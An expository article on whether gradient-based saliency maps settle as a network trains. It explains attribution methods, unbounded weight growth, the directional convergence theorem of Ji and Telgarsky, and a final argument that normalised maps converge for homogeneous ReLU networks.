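# Do saliency maps converge as a neural network trains?

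## What a saliency map is, and why it might never settle

A saliency map is a picture that explains one decision of a neural network by scoring every part of the input. For a photograph the parts are pixels, for a sentence they are words, and a high score marks a part to which the network's output is sensitive. A radiologist might use such a map to see which region of a scan lies behind a network's diagnosis. An engineer might use one to find out whether a network that labels animals responds to the animal or to the grass around it. (Vision scientists use the same term for maps of where people's eyes land first, which is a separate subject.)

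The map depends on the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so it changes as training goes on. If it eventually settles, it depends only on the network and its data. Otherwise, it also depends on when someone stopped training, and two people who stopped at different times could get different explanations of the same decision.

### Two gradients that are easy to confuse

An image classifier takes an image $x$, which to a computer is a long list of pixel values, and computes one raw score for each class on its list. These raw scores are the logits, written $S_c(x)$ for class $c$, and the class with the highest logit is the classifier's answer. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

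$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

Training starts from images with known labels. The training loss is a single number that measures how badly the network does on these images. It is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, added up over all the training images. Gradient descent lowers the loss in steps. At each step, a program calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in every weight, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

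That list of responses is the parameter gradient, the derivative of the training loss with respect to the weights. It has one entry per weight and depends on the whole training set. The input gradient is the derivative of the network's output with respect to a single image, with the weights held fixed, so it has one entry per pixel value. Backpropagation computes both, and researchers often call either one "the gradient". The difference matters for the founding result in this area. In *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved that the parameter gradient of certain networks converges in direction, and they named the convergence of saliency maps, which come from the input gradient, as a consequence.

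### The plain map and how to read it

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels. There the size of each pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network's score is a far more complicated function, but close to one particular image $x_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that linear function are the input gradient at $x_0$. To get one value per pixel, they dropped the signs and kept the largest entry among the colour channels:

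$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{ijk}} \right| \quad \text{at } x = x_0$$

Here $i$ and $j$ are the pixel's row and column, and $k$ is the colour channel. Computing the map takes only one backward pass through the network.

If an image has two pixels and the score is $3x_1 - 0.5x_2$, the map is (3, 0.5), so the first pixel is bright and the second is dim. Raising the first pixel by 0.1 raises the score by 0.3, while raising the second by the same amount lowers it by 0.05. The map shows the sizes of these effects but not their signs.

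Real maps are harder to read. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) shows one for a photograph of a gazelle, with lighter pixels for larger derivatives. The bright areas match the animal roughly at best, and bright specks are scattered over the picture. A tiny change to a bright pixel would move the gazelle score more than the same change to a darker one. This doesn't mean that the bright pixel counted in favour of "gazelle", or that blanking it out would change the answer. A few pixels usually have far larger derivatives than the rest, and the picture may come out almost entirely black unless the person drawing the map caps them. *SmoothGrad* caps them at the 99th percentile.

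Still, the bright areas carry some information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 localisation contest. They got 46.4% of the test images wrong, against 29.9% for the winner, although their network had been trained only on class labels, without boxes. They also used colour segmentation to get from the map to the box, so the result doesn't come from the map alone. Smilkov and colleagues left open whether the specks in the maps reflect how the network classifies or have some more superficial cause, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) treats the question as still uncertain.

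### Four common variants

Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the input gradient by the pixel's value. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) described it in *Not Just a Black Box* as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. In the two-pixel example, an image with values (0, 4) gets scores of 0 and −2, so the pixel that was bright in the plain map now scores 0. Similarly, in real images where black has the value 0, a black ball on a white background always scores 0.

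Integrated Gradients averages the input gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$, such as a black image, to the real image, and multiplies by the difference between the two:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced Integrated Gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to fix a specific failure of the plain gradient. Their example is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a plain gradient map would give the input no importance, although the input is the only reason the output is 1. Integrated Gradients gives the input a score of 1. In general, its scores add up to the difference between the output at the image and the output at the baseline.

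SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, adds random noise to the image $n$ times and averages the $n$ maps:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{1}^{n} M_c\big(x + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)\big)$$

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works further inside the network. It takes the derivative of a logit with respect to the last convolutional layer, a stack of coarse grids that each respond to some visual feature. It averages the derivative over each grid to get that grid's weight, adds up the weighted grids, and sets negative values to zero. The result is a blurry map of the regions that raise the logit, with 14 by 14 cells in the networks the paper used.

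### Why the weights never stop growing

The loss gives a reason to doubt that saliency maps converge. The margin of a training example is the amount by which the correct class's logit exceeds the largest logit among the wrong classes. With two classes, a single output is enough, and the margin is the label (+1 or −1) times that output. The cross-entropy loss of an example with margin $m$ is then $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$, which is positive however large $m$ is.

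Doubling all the weights of a linear classifier doubles every margin and changes no decision. An example with margin 2 goes to margin 4, and its loss drops from 0.127 to 0.018; another doubling takes it to 0.0003. For a misclassified example, a margin of −1 becomes −2, and the loss rises from 1.31 to 2.13. So scaling up the weights may raise or lower the training loss while the classifier still makes mistakes on the training set, but always lowers it once every training example is classified correctly.

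Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, made this precise for linear classifiers. If some set of weights classifies every example correctly, then adding a positive multiple of it to any current weights lowers the loss on every example. The gradient is therefore never zero at finite weights, and gradient descent with small enough steps makes the weights grow without bound. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the conclusion to homogeneous networks, where multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$. Networks of $L$ layers with ReLU units (which replace negative values with zero) are homogeneous if they have no bias terms, the constants that layers usually add. Once the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly,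 the length of the weight vector grows in proportion to $(\log t)^{1/L}$, where $t$ is training time.

The growth is slow, but it is easy to see in practice. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, for 4,000 passes through the data (epochs), and recorded the length of its last layer's weights:

| Epoch | Weight length | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
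|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2000 | 25.9 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4000 | 27.54 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

Between epochs 2000 and 4000 the network made no training errors, but its weights still grew by 6%. Over the whole run, the loss on held-out validation images more than doubled while the error on them fell. The loss rose because larger weights make the network more confident in its remaining mistakes, and the loss is higher for confident mistakes. The network was trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights that many practitioners use. Weight decay gives the loss a finite minimum and removes this source of weight growth.

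The input gradient grows with the weights. In a homogeneous network, multiplying the weights by $c$ multiplies the logit by $c^L$ for every image, so the input gradient is also multiplied by $c^L$. With five layers, scaling the weights up by 10% makes the raw map 61% stronger. Lyu and Li's rate implies that $c^L$ grows like $\log t$ at any depth.

A map of the probability goes the other way. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, wrote out the derivative:

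$$\nabla_x P_i = P_i\Big[\nabla_x S_i - \sum_j P_j \nabla_x S_j\Big]$$

When $P_i$ gets close to 1, the sum in the brackets approaches $\nabla_x S_i$ and the two terms cancel; when $P_i$ gets close to 0, the factor in front makes the whole expression vanish. Long training pushes the probabilities of the training images towards these extremes. The raw values therefore either grow without limit or shrink to zero, depending on which output we differentiate, and neither version can converge to a useful map.

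### What could settle, and how to measure it

The remedy is to divide the map by its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The normalised map keeps only the pattern, so multiplying all the weights of a homogeneous network by a constant does not change it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats the same separation of scale from direction as essential for classifiers on separable data, where the direction converges even though the scale grows without limit.

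For a two-class linear classifier, the input gradient is the weight vector, which is the same for every image. Soudry and colleagues proved that the direction of this vector converges to that of the separator with the largest margin, so the normalised saliency map also converges.

A deep network is harder to analyse because its weights can change direction as they grow. Ji and Telgarsky trained a two-layer network with 10,000 hidden units on points in a plane and found that its prediction surface kept changing well after it had classified every point correctly. Lyu and Li constructed a smooth homogeneous function for which the weights circle forever under idealised gradient descent and never approach any direction. The input gradient can also be sensitive to small changes in the image. As Smilkov and colleagues gradually changed a photograph by an amount no human could see, the derivative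 for one pixel fluctuated sharply. In a ReLU network, the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, which a small change in either the weights or the image can cause.

The usual measure of change between two maps $a$ and $b$ is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two maps have the same pattern, 0 when the patterns have nothing in common, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. It ignores the maps' overall magnitude, so they don't need to be normalised first. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 pixel values, two random signed maps typically score within about 0.02 of zero, so even a similarity of 0.3 is far from chance. The chance level is much higher for unsigned maps, because all their entries are positive. Two unrelated maps with normally distributed values score about 0.64 once their signs are removed.

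Comparing each checkpoint (a copy of the network saved during training) only with the one before it can make a map seem to converge when it doesn't. Suppose a map turned by one degree in the first epoch, half a degree in the second, a third of a degree in the third, and so on. The similarity between neighbouring checkpoints would approach 1, but the total rotation, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … degrees, would grow without limit, so the map would never settle. Comparing checkpoints that are far apart is a better test.

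### Four things called convergence

The main question is whether the normalised map for one fixed image approaches a limit as a single network continues to train over a single training run.

Convergence across seeds means that training runs with different seeds arrive at the same map. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Every run could settle, but each on a different map. Woerl and colleagues found that input gradients vary considerably between such runs. In their paper, what converges is an average over $n$ networks, and its random error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

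Other work varies the size of the network. Wang, Siskind and Wang (2024), in *Great Minds Think Alike*, measured the cosine similarity between the input gradients of separately trained networks and reported that it rises as the networks get wider. Their "convergence trend" is across widths, and every network was measured after training had finished.

Finally, some methods average over random samples, and the average converges as the number of samples grows. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in a SmoothGrad map beyond 50 noisy copies of the image. The network's weights stay fixed during this averaging, so a map that looks stable at 50 samples can still change with another hundred epochs of training.

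## The theorem that weights converge in direction

For a given image, a saliency map changes during training only because the weights change. The weights grow without bound, so they cannot converge themselves, but their direction might. Ji and Telgarsky proved that it does for a broad class of deep networks. Their Theorem 3.1 concerns the weight vector $W_t$ at training time $t$, divided by its length:

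$$\widetilde{W}_t = \frac{W_t}{\|W_t\|}$$

Dividing the weight vector by its length gives a vector of length 1, which is a point on the unit sphere. This point moves during training, but under the theorem's conditions its path has finite length. The distance it has left to travel therefore shrinks to zero, so the point approaches a single limit, and the direction of the weights converges.

### What the theorem assumes

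The network sorts inputs into two classes and has a single output $\Phi(x; W)$, so training example $i$, with label $y_i$, has margin $p_i(W) = y_i\,\Phi(x_i; W)$. The training loss adds up a penalty for each of the $n$ examples:

$$\mathcal{L}(W) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(p_i(W)\big)$$

The penalty $\ell(z)$ is either the logistic loss $\ln(1 + e^{-z})$, which is cross-entropy for two classes, or the exponential loss $e^{-z}$. For large margins they are almost the same. At a margin of 5, the logistic loss is 0.00672 and the exponential loss is 0.00674. Most image classifiers have more than two classes. Ji and Telgarsky expected their tools to carry over directly to that case but did not write out the proof.

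The theorem is about gradient flow, an idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, in which the weights follow a continuous path:

$$\frac{dW_t}{dt} = -\nabla \mathcal{L}(W_t)$$

In a ReLU network, the gradient in this equation is undefined at the kinks, the weight settings where a unit switches on or off. The theorem replaces it there with the Clarke subdifferential, which contains the limits of nearby gradients as the weights approach the kink, and all weighted averages of those limits. For example, a ReLU unit $\max(0, z)$ has slope 0 when $z < 0$ and slope 1 when $z > 0$, so its subdifferential at zero contains every number from 0 to 1.

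The theorem also requires the total loss over all the examples to start below $\ell(0)$, which is 1 for the exponential loss and $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ for the logistic loss. An example that the network gets wrong has a margin of zero or less, so its loss alone is at least $\ell(0)$. The network must therefore already classify every example correctly. Perfect accuracy isn't enough, because a hundred examples with a margin of 1 each have a total exponential loss of 36.8. But scaling up the weights fixes this. In a homogeneous network with five layers, making all the weights 36% larger raises those margins to 4.65 and brings the total loss down to 0.95.

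The theorem therefore applies only from a late stage of training. Ji and Telgarsky did not explain how a network reaches that stage, which other theories must cover. This let them avoid any assumption about the network's width or initial weights.

### Which layers qualify

The network must be homogeneous, and whether it is depends on its layers. When all the weights grow by a factor of $c$, each linear or convolutional layer contributes one factor of $c$ to the output. ReLU units pass a positive factor through unchanged, and so do max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small patch. A network can stack any number of these layers and remain homogeneous.

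Biases usually break this property. Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues (2022), in *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks*, give a two-layer example, which for one hidden unit is

$$f(x) = w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

Doubling all four parameters multiplies the first term by 4 but the final bias $b_2$ only by 2, so no single power of 2 describes the change in the sum. The first-layer bias $b_1$ doesn't cause this problem, because it scales by the same factor as $w_1$. Lyu and Li kept the first-layer biases in a network and removed the others. Ji and Telgarsky appended a 1 to every input in their experiment on points in a plane, which has the same effect as adding first-layer biases.

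A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, as in $w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x + x)$. The added $x$ has no weight, so it doesn't grow when the weights do. If $w_1$, $w_2$ and $x$ are all 1, doubling the weights triples the output. If $w_1$ is 3 instead, doubling the weights multiplies the output by 3.5.

These exclusions matter because skip connections and biases are common. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) described non-homogeneous networks as arguably more common in deep learning than homogeneous ones. They extended the theorem to a class of nearly homogeneous networks that includes some with skip connections.

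### Why a rising margin was not enough

For linear classifiers, Soudry and colleagues had already proved convergence by writing the weights at step $t$ as

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\ln t + \rho(t)$$

where $\hat{w}$ points towards the separator with the largest margin. For almost every dataset the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded, so the first term eventually swamps it. The reason lies in how the examples share control over the weights. With the exponential loss, each example pulls the weights towards itself with a strength of $e^{-\text{margin}}$. If two examples have margins of 10 and 20, the closer one pulls about 22,000 times as hard. Once the weights have doubled, the margins are 20 and 40 and the ratio is about 485 million. In the long run only the examples closest to the boundary, the support vectors, decide where the weights go.

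In a linear classifier, each example always pulls the weights in the same direction. In a deep network, it pulls them along the gradient of its margin with respect to the weights. That gradient changes as the weights change, so the argument no longer applies. Ji and Telgarsky point out that earlier papers on deep networks often just assumed that the weights converge in direction.

Lyu and Li came closest to a proof. They looked at the normalised margin, the smallest margin of any training example divided by $\|W\|^L$, which removes the effect of the weights' length. It can dip for short periods during training. To get a quantity that never dips, they replaced the smallest margin with a smoothed version computed from the loss:

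$$\tilde{\alpha}(W) = \frac{\ell^{-1}\big(\mathcal{L}(W)\big)}{\|W\|^L}$$

With the exponential loss, the numerator is $-\ln \sum_i e^{-p_i(W)}$. For three examples with margins 3, 5 and 8, it is 2.87, a little below the true minimum of 3. If the classifier is linear and its weights double, the numerator becomes 5.98, which is 2.99 when divided by the same factor of 2. So the smoothing makes less difference as the weights grow.

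Lyu and Li proved that the smoothed margin never falls once the loss is below the threshold. It is also bounded above, because the margins of weight vectors of length 1 are bounded, so it converges to some positive number $a$.

That settles what happens to the margin, but not whether the direction converges. The direction of the weights traces a path on a sphere, and such a path always has at least one limit point, a point it keeps coming arbitrarily close to. Lyu and Li showed that every limit point is the direction of a KKT point, a set of weights that meets the first-order conditions for the largest margin at a given weight length. But they did not show that there is only one limit point. The direction converges along some sequences of moments in training, but different sequences might lead to different limits.

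One of their inequalities shows how narrow the gap was. Let $s = \ln \|W\|$ serve as the clock, so that equal intervals correspond to equal percentage growth in the weights. Then

$$\frac{d \ln \tilde{\alpha}}{ds} \;\geq\; L \left\| \frac{d\widetilde{W}}{ds} \right\|^2$$

The smoothed margin can only rise by a finite amount, so the square of the turning speed adds up to a finite total. The length of the path is the total of the speed itself, which can still be infinite. If the direction turned at speed $1/s$, the squares would have a finite total but the path would be infinitely long, just as a map's turns of 1 degree, then 1/2, then 1/3, and so on would add up without limit.

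### The Mexican hat

The path of the direction really is infinite for the function on which the weights circle for ever. Lyu and Li adapted this function from the "Mexican hat" function in Absil, Mahony and Andrews (2005), *Convergence of the Iterates of Descent Methods for Analytic Cost Functions*. The "network" has just three weights, and every training example has the same margin. The first two coordinates of the point $\widetilde{W}$ have a distance $r$ from the centre and an angle $\varphi$. The margin is $\|W\|^L (1 - f)$, where for $r < 1$

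$$f = e^{-\frac{1}{1-r^2}}\left(1 - C(r)\,\sin\!\Big(\varphi - \frac{1}{1-r^2}\Big)\right)$$

and $f = 0$ on the rim, where $r = 1$. The factor $C(r)$ lies between 0 and 1.

Since the normalised margin is $1 - f$, training pushes $f$ down towards zero and the direction out towards the rim. The sine term gives $f$ a spiral groove that winds ever more tightly as it nears the rim. Lyu and Li proved that weights which start on the curve $\varphi = 1/(1 - r^2)$ stay on it. The angle $\varphi$ grows without limit as $r$ approaches 1, so the direction circles for ever and every point of the rim is a limit point.

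On this curve the sine term is zero and $f$ equals $e^{-\varphi}$, so each full turn cuts the shortfall in the margin by a factor of $e^{2\pi}$, about 535. After two turns the shortfall is almost zero, but each further turn is still about $2\pi$ long. Someone watching only the loss or the margin could not tell that the weights were still changing direction.

The function is homogeneous, and its hat part has derivatives of every order, so neither homogeneity nor smoothness prevents this behaviour. According to Ji and Telgarsky, the homogeneous Mexican hat meets every condition of their directional convergence theorem except definability.

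### What definability rules out

The sine term changes sign infinitely many times along a straight line from the hat's centre to its rim. Definability is a condition that forbids this kind of oscillation.

Formally, a function is definable if its graph belongs to an o-minimal structure, which is a collection of sets that includes the solution set of every polynomial equation. Unions, intersections, complements, products and projections of sets in the collection must also belong to it. The crucial requirement is that every set in the collection that lies on the number line consists of finitely many points and intervals.

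The sine function on the whole number line is not definable, because it has infinitely many separate zeros. The Mexican hat function is ruled out for the same reason. A definable function of one variable can switch between rising and falling only a finite number of times. Eventually it only rises, only falls or stays constant, so it either approaches a limit or goes to positive or negative infinity.

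Ordinary networks are definable, as the theorem requires. Every output of a linear, convolutional, ReLU or max-pooling layer is a polynomial in the layer's inputs and weights, or the largest of several polynomials, and composing definable functions gives another definable function. The exponential in the loss is harder to accommodate, but the logician Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that some o-minimal structure contains both the polynomials and the exponential function. Biases and skip connections are definable too, so the theorem excludes them only because they break homogeneity.

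*Towards Understanding Gradient Flow Dynamics of Homogeneous Neural Networks Beyond the Origin* (2025) describes definability as a mild technical assumption that all modern deep networks satisfy. That description is fair for the layers in the theorem, though networks with sine units would be an exception.

### How the proof bounds the path

The smoothed margin $\tilde{\alpha}$ increases towards a finite limit $a$. Ji and Telgarsky proved that the shortfall $a - \tilde{\alpha}$ shrinks whenever the direction of the weights moves, and that the direction can move only a finite total distance as the shortfall shrinks to zero.

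To measure that distance, they split every gradient into two parts. The radial part points along the weight vector and changes only its length. The spherical part is perpendicular to the weight vector and turns it. Take two weights, (3, 4), with length 5, which are moving at velocity (1, 0.5). The radial part of this velocity is (0.6, 0.8), and the spherical part is what remains, (0.4, −0.3), which has length 0.5. On the unit sphere the direction therefore moves at speed 0.5/5 = 0.1. In general, if $\zeta_t$ is the length of the path up to time $t$, then

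$$\frac{d\zeta_t}{dt} = \frac{\|\nabla_{\!\perp} \mathcal{L}(W_t)\|}{\|W_t\|}$$

where $\nabla_{\!\perp}$ stands for the spherical part of the gradient and $\nabla_{\!r}$ for the radial part. (At kinks, the proof uses the shortest vector in the Clarke subdifferential instead of the gradient.) Dividing the growth rate of the smoothed margin by this speed gives the margin gained for each unit of distance:

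$$\frac{d\tilde{\alpha}}{d\zeta} = \|W\| \left( \frac{\|\nabla_{\!r} \mathcal{L}\|}{\|\nabla_{\!\perp} \mathcal{L}\|}\,\|\nabla_{\!r}\tilde{\alpha}\| + \|\nabla_{\!\perp}\tilde{\alpha}\| \right)$$

If this gain per unit of distance always stayed above some fixed positive number, the proof would be complete, because a finite total gain would limit the path to a finite length. But the gain can shrink to zero as the margin approaches its limit. On the Mexican hat function, it shrinks so fast that the path is infinitely long even though the total gain is finite.

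The Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz inequality controls how fast the gain can shrink. In its simplest form, it concerns a function $f$ that is falling towards zero:

$$\Psi'\big(f(x)\big)\,\|\nabla f(x)\| \geq 1$$

Here $\Psi$ is a desingularising function, an increasing function with $\Psi(0) = 0$ that stretches the scale on which we measure height. The bowl $f(x) = x^2$ flattens towards the bottom, where its slope $2|x|$ vanishes. With $\Psi(z) = \sqrt{z}$, the stretched height is $|x|$, which has slope 1 everywhere except at the bottom. A path that follows the slope down from height $z$ therefore has length $\sqrt{z}$. In general, the path from height $z$ has length at most $\Psi(z)$. No such function exists for the Mexican hat, because the rest of the path is infinitely long, however little height remains.

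The proof that $\Psi$ exists for definable functions is where the ban on oscillation pays off. In a bounded region, it works roughly as follows:

1. For each height, find the gentlest slope at any point of that height.
2. Definability guarantees a smooth, definable curve that runs down to height zero through points at most twice as steep as the gentlest point at the same height. This curve has finite length.
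3. Going down the curve, the height drops by at most the local slope for each unit of distance, so by at most twice the gentlest slope.
4. A gradient flow always takes the steepest way down, so its height drops by at least the gentlest slope for each unit of distance. The flow's path can therefore be at most twice as long as the curve.

As Absil and colleagues recount, Łojasiewicz proved in the early 1980s that a bounded gradient flow converges if the function is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Neither condition holds here, since the weights are unbounded and a ReLU network is not analytic. Later versions allowed weights to go to infinity, but they required either analytic functions or a structure in which nothing grows faster than a polynomial, and the second option excludes the exponential in the loss. Ji and Telgarsky had to rebuild much of the theory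 to handle kinks, unbounded weights and exponentials together.

They ended up with two inequalities for two situations. Sometimes turning has much more effect on the smoothed margin than growing does, with a spherical gradient at least about $\|W\|^{L/3}$ times the radial one. In that situation they proved

$$\Psi'(a - \tilde{\alpha})\,\|W\|\,\|\nabla\tilde{\alpha}\| \geq 1$$

The extra factor $\|W\|$ appears because the same sideways step turns a long vector less than a short one. The inequality and the formula for $d\tilde{\alpha}/d\zeta$ together give a lower bound on the margin gained per unit of distance.

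When the spherical gradient is smaller than that, the weights move almost straight outwards. The radial part of the loss gradient is then larger than the spherical part by a factor of at least a constant times $\|W\|^{2L/3}$, so the direction hardly changes while the margin grows. A weaker inequality is therefore enough, with $\|W\|^{1+L/3}$ in place of $\|W\|$. To prove it, Ji and Telgarsky used the map $x \mapsto x/\|x\|^{1+\lambda}$, with $\lambda > 0$, which sends very distant weights to points near the origin, where the inequality for bounded regions applies.

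Both situations lead to the same conclusion. For some constant $c$ and all late enough times,

$$\frac{d\zeta_t}{dt} \leq -c\,\frac{d}{dt}\Psi(a - \tilde{\alpha}_t)$$

Adding this up from time $t_0$ onwards shows that the rest of the path has length at most $c\,\Psi(a - \tilde{\alpha}_{t_0})$, which is finite. The proof shows that $\Psi$ exists but gives no formula for it, so it doesn't show how long convergence takes.

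*Early Directional Convergence in Deep Homogeneous Neural Networks for Small Initializations* (2024) also uses the first of the two inequalities to study networks early in training, when their weights are still small.

### What converges along with the weights

Once the direction converges, so do the normalised margins of all the training examples. This is Corollary 3.2, and it takes one line to prove. Because the network is homogeneous,

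$$\frac{p_i(W_t)}{\|W_t\|^L} = p_i(\widetilde{W}_t)$$

and the right-hand side is a continuous function of a point that converges. If the normalised margins of two examples approach 0.2 and 0.5, their raw margins both grow without bound, but the second ends up 2.5 times as large as the first. The smallest of these limits is $a$, which is positive, so no training example drifts back to the decision boundary.

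The same argument applies to any input, including images the network never saw in training, because the output for a fixed input is also homogeneous and continuous in the weights. If the normalised output for a new image approaches a nonzero number, the network's decision on that image eventually stops changing. If it approaches zero, the image lies on the limiting decision boundary, and the theorem allows the decision to keep flipping.

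Ji and Telgarsky started from the concern that a network's predictions might keep changing for as long as training continues. The corollary largely rules this out for networks that meet their conditions. But it applies to the output's values, and a saliency map consists of the output's derivatives. The paper's remark about saliency maps accompanies its second theorem, which is about how the weights align with the parameter gradient and requires a smoother network.

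The theorem also does not specify which direction the weights approach. For a linear classifier, the only possible direction is that of the separator with the largest margin. A deep network can have many KKT points, and Lyu and Li note that it is easy to construct cases in which training ends at one whose margin is not the largest possible. Two runs with different seeds can therefore each converge in direction, but to different networks.

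Since 2020, papers have credited Lyu and Li with the result on limit points and Ji and Telgarsky with proving convergence to a single direction. *Watch Your Step* (November 2026), a paper on the Adam training method, still credits them this way.

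## From converging weights to converging maps

Converging outputs do not guarantee converging saliency maps, because a function can converge while its derivative doesn't. As $n$ grows, $\sin(nx)/n$ shrinks to zero everywhere, but its slope, $\cos(nx)$, keeps oscillating between −1 and 1.

The alignment theorem of Ji and Telgarsky concerns the parameter gradient, so the step from weights to maps needs a separate argument.

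### The alignment theorem

Theorem 4.1 compares the weight vector $W_t$ with the negative parameter gradient $-\nabla\mathcal{L}(W_t)$, the direction in which gradient flow moves the weights at time $t$. Let $\theta_t$ be the angle between them. The theorem keeps the conditions for directional convergence and adds that the margin $p_i$ of every training example must have a locally Lipschitz gradient with respect to the weights. Then

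$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \theta_t = 0$$

so the weights and the negative parameter gradient converge to the same direction. Late in training, gradient flow moves the weights almost straight outwards.

A gradient is locally Lipschitz if, near any point, it changes by at most a constant times the distance moved, so it can have kinks but not jumps. The slope of a ReLU unit jumps from 0 to 1, so ordinary ReLU networks fail the condition, as do networks with max-pooling. The slope of the squared ReLU, $\max(0, z)^2$, is $2\max(0, z)$, which has no jump. Ji and Telgarsky used squared ReLU units in their experiment on points in a plane so that both of their theorems would apply.

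The proof works with the smoothed margin before normalisation, $\alpha(W) = \ell^{-1}(\mathcal{L}(W))$. It rises as the loss falls, so its gradient points exactly opposite to the loss gradient, and $\theta_t$ is also the angle between $W_t$ and $\nabla\alpha(W_t)$. Euler's theorem then gives the part of this gradient that points along the weights. For a function $f$ that is homogeneous of degree $L$,

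$$\langle \nabla f(W), W \rangle = L f(W)$$

For example, $f = w_1 w_2$ has gradient $(w_2, w_1)$, whose inner product with $(w_1, w_2)$ is $2w_1w_2$. The smoothed margin is not exactly homogeneous, but it approaches the smallest margin, which is. Therefore

$$\left\langle \frac{\nabla\alpha(W_t)}{\|W_t\|^{L-1}}, \widetilde{W}_t \right\rangle \to aL$$

where $a$ is the limit of the normalised smoothed margin. The angle now depends only on the length of the rescaled gradient. If $aL = 2$, a rescaled gradient of length 2 points straight along the weights, and one of length 4 makes an angle of 60 degrees with them.

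Lyu and Li had already shown that the angle becomes as small as we like at some moments in training. Between those moments it might open up again. The smallest margin can belong to one training example at one moment and to another at the next, and its gradient jumps at the switch. To exclude this, Ji and Telgarsky followed the squared length of the rescaled gradient,

$$\mathcal{J}(W) = \frac{\|\nabla\alpha(W)\|^2}{\|W\|^{2L-2}}$$

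If the angle opened up again, $\mathcal{J}$ would rise by a definite amount. They proved that $\mathcal{J}$ rises no faster than a constant times $|\ell'(\alpha)|\,\|W\|^{L-2}\sin^2\theta$. The normalised smoothed margin grows at least as fast as another constant times the same expression with $\tan^2\theta$ in place of $\sin^2\theta$, and its total growth is finite. The total increase in $\mathcal{J}$ still to come therefore shrinks toward zero, so the angle stays closed.

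This argument does not need definability if the margins are twice continuously differentiable, so it applies even to the Mexican hat function, on which the weights circle forever. There the parameter gradient aligns with the weights and circles with them. Alignment alone therefore cannot guarantee convergence.

### The wrong gradient for a saliency map

The parameter gradient and the input gradient have different numbers of entries. In the experiment on points in a plane, the network had 10,000 hidden units with three trainable weights each, so its parameter gradient had 30,000 entries and its input gradient had three.

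Ji and Telgarsky mention saliency maps only in their abstract and introduction. They remark that if gradients do not converge in direction, saliency maps can keep changing however long training lasts. They don't say which gradient they mean. The consequences they prove are about margins, and neither the theorems nor the appendices contain a statement about input gradients. The paper doesn't prove the claim about saliency maps, although it contains most of what a proof needs.

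### The missing step

Scaling all the weights of a homogeneous network up or down leaves the normalised map unchanged. If $g(x; W)$ is the input gradient of the output $\Phi(x; W)$ at image $x$, this means that

$$\frac{g(x; W_t)}{\|g(x; W_t)\|} = \frac{g(x; \widetilde{W}_t)}{\|g(x; \widetilde{W}_t)\|}$$

The normalised map therefore depends only on the weights' direction, which converges to some limit $\overline{W}$. If the input gradient at $x$ is continuous in the weights at $\overline{W}$ and nonzero there, the normalised map converges to $g(x; \overline{W})/\|g(x; \overline{W})\|$.

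This argument relies on directional convergence but not on alignment, so it covers networks with ordinary ReLU units and max-pooling, which Theorem 4.1 does not. It also covers gradient times input, which multiplies each entry of the gradient by a fixed pixel value, as long as the product is not zero in the limit.

The input gradient must not be zero in the limit because a vector can shrink to zero without keeping a direction. Suppose the gradient at $\widetilde{W}_t$ went through the values (0.1, 0), (0, 0.01), (0.001, 0) and so on. It would converge to zero, but the normalised map would alternate between the two pixels for ever. In a ReLU network without biases, this can only happen if the output also goes to zero. Multiplying the image by $c > 0$ multiplies the output of such a network by $c$, so Euler's theorem applies to the pixels as well as to the weights:

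$$\langle g(x; \overline{W}), x \rangle = \Phi(x; \overline{W})$$

If the limit network gives the image a nonzero output, the left-hand side is not zero, so the map isn't either.

Continuity fails only at kinks. In a two-layer network without biases, a ReLU unit with weights $w_j$ switches at the images where $w_j \cdot x = 0$. These images form a hyperplane, which has zero volume. Deeper networks have more complicated kinks, but the set of images where the input gradient jumps still has zero volume. (A unit's input may be exactly zero over a whole region, but its gradient is also zero there, so switching the unit on or off doesn't change the network's input gradient.) An image with a little continuous random noise added will almost surely avoid the kinks of a given limit network.

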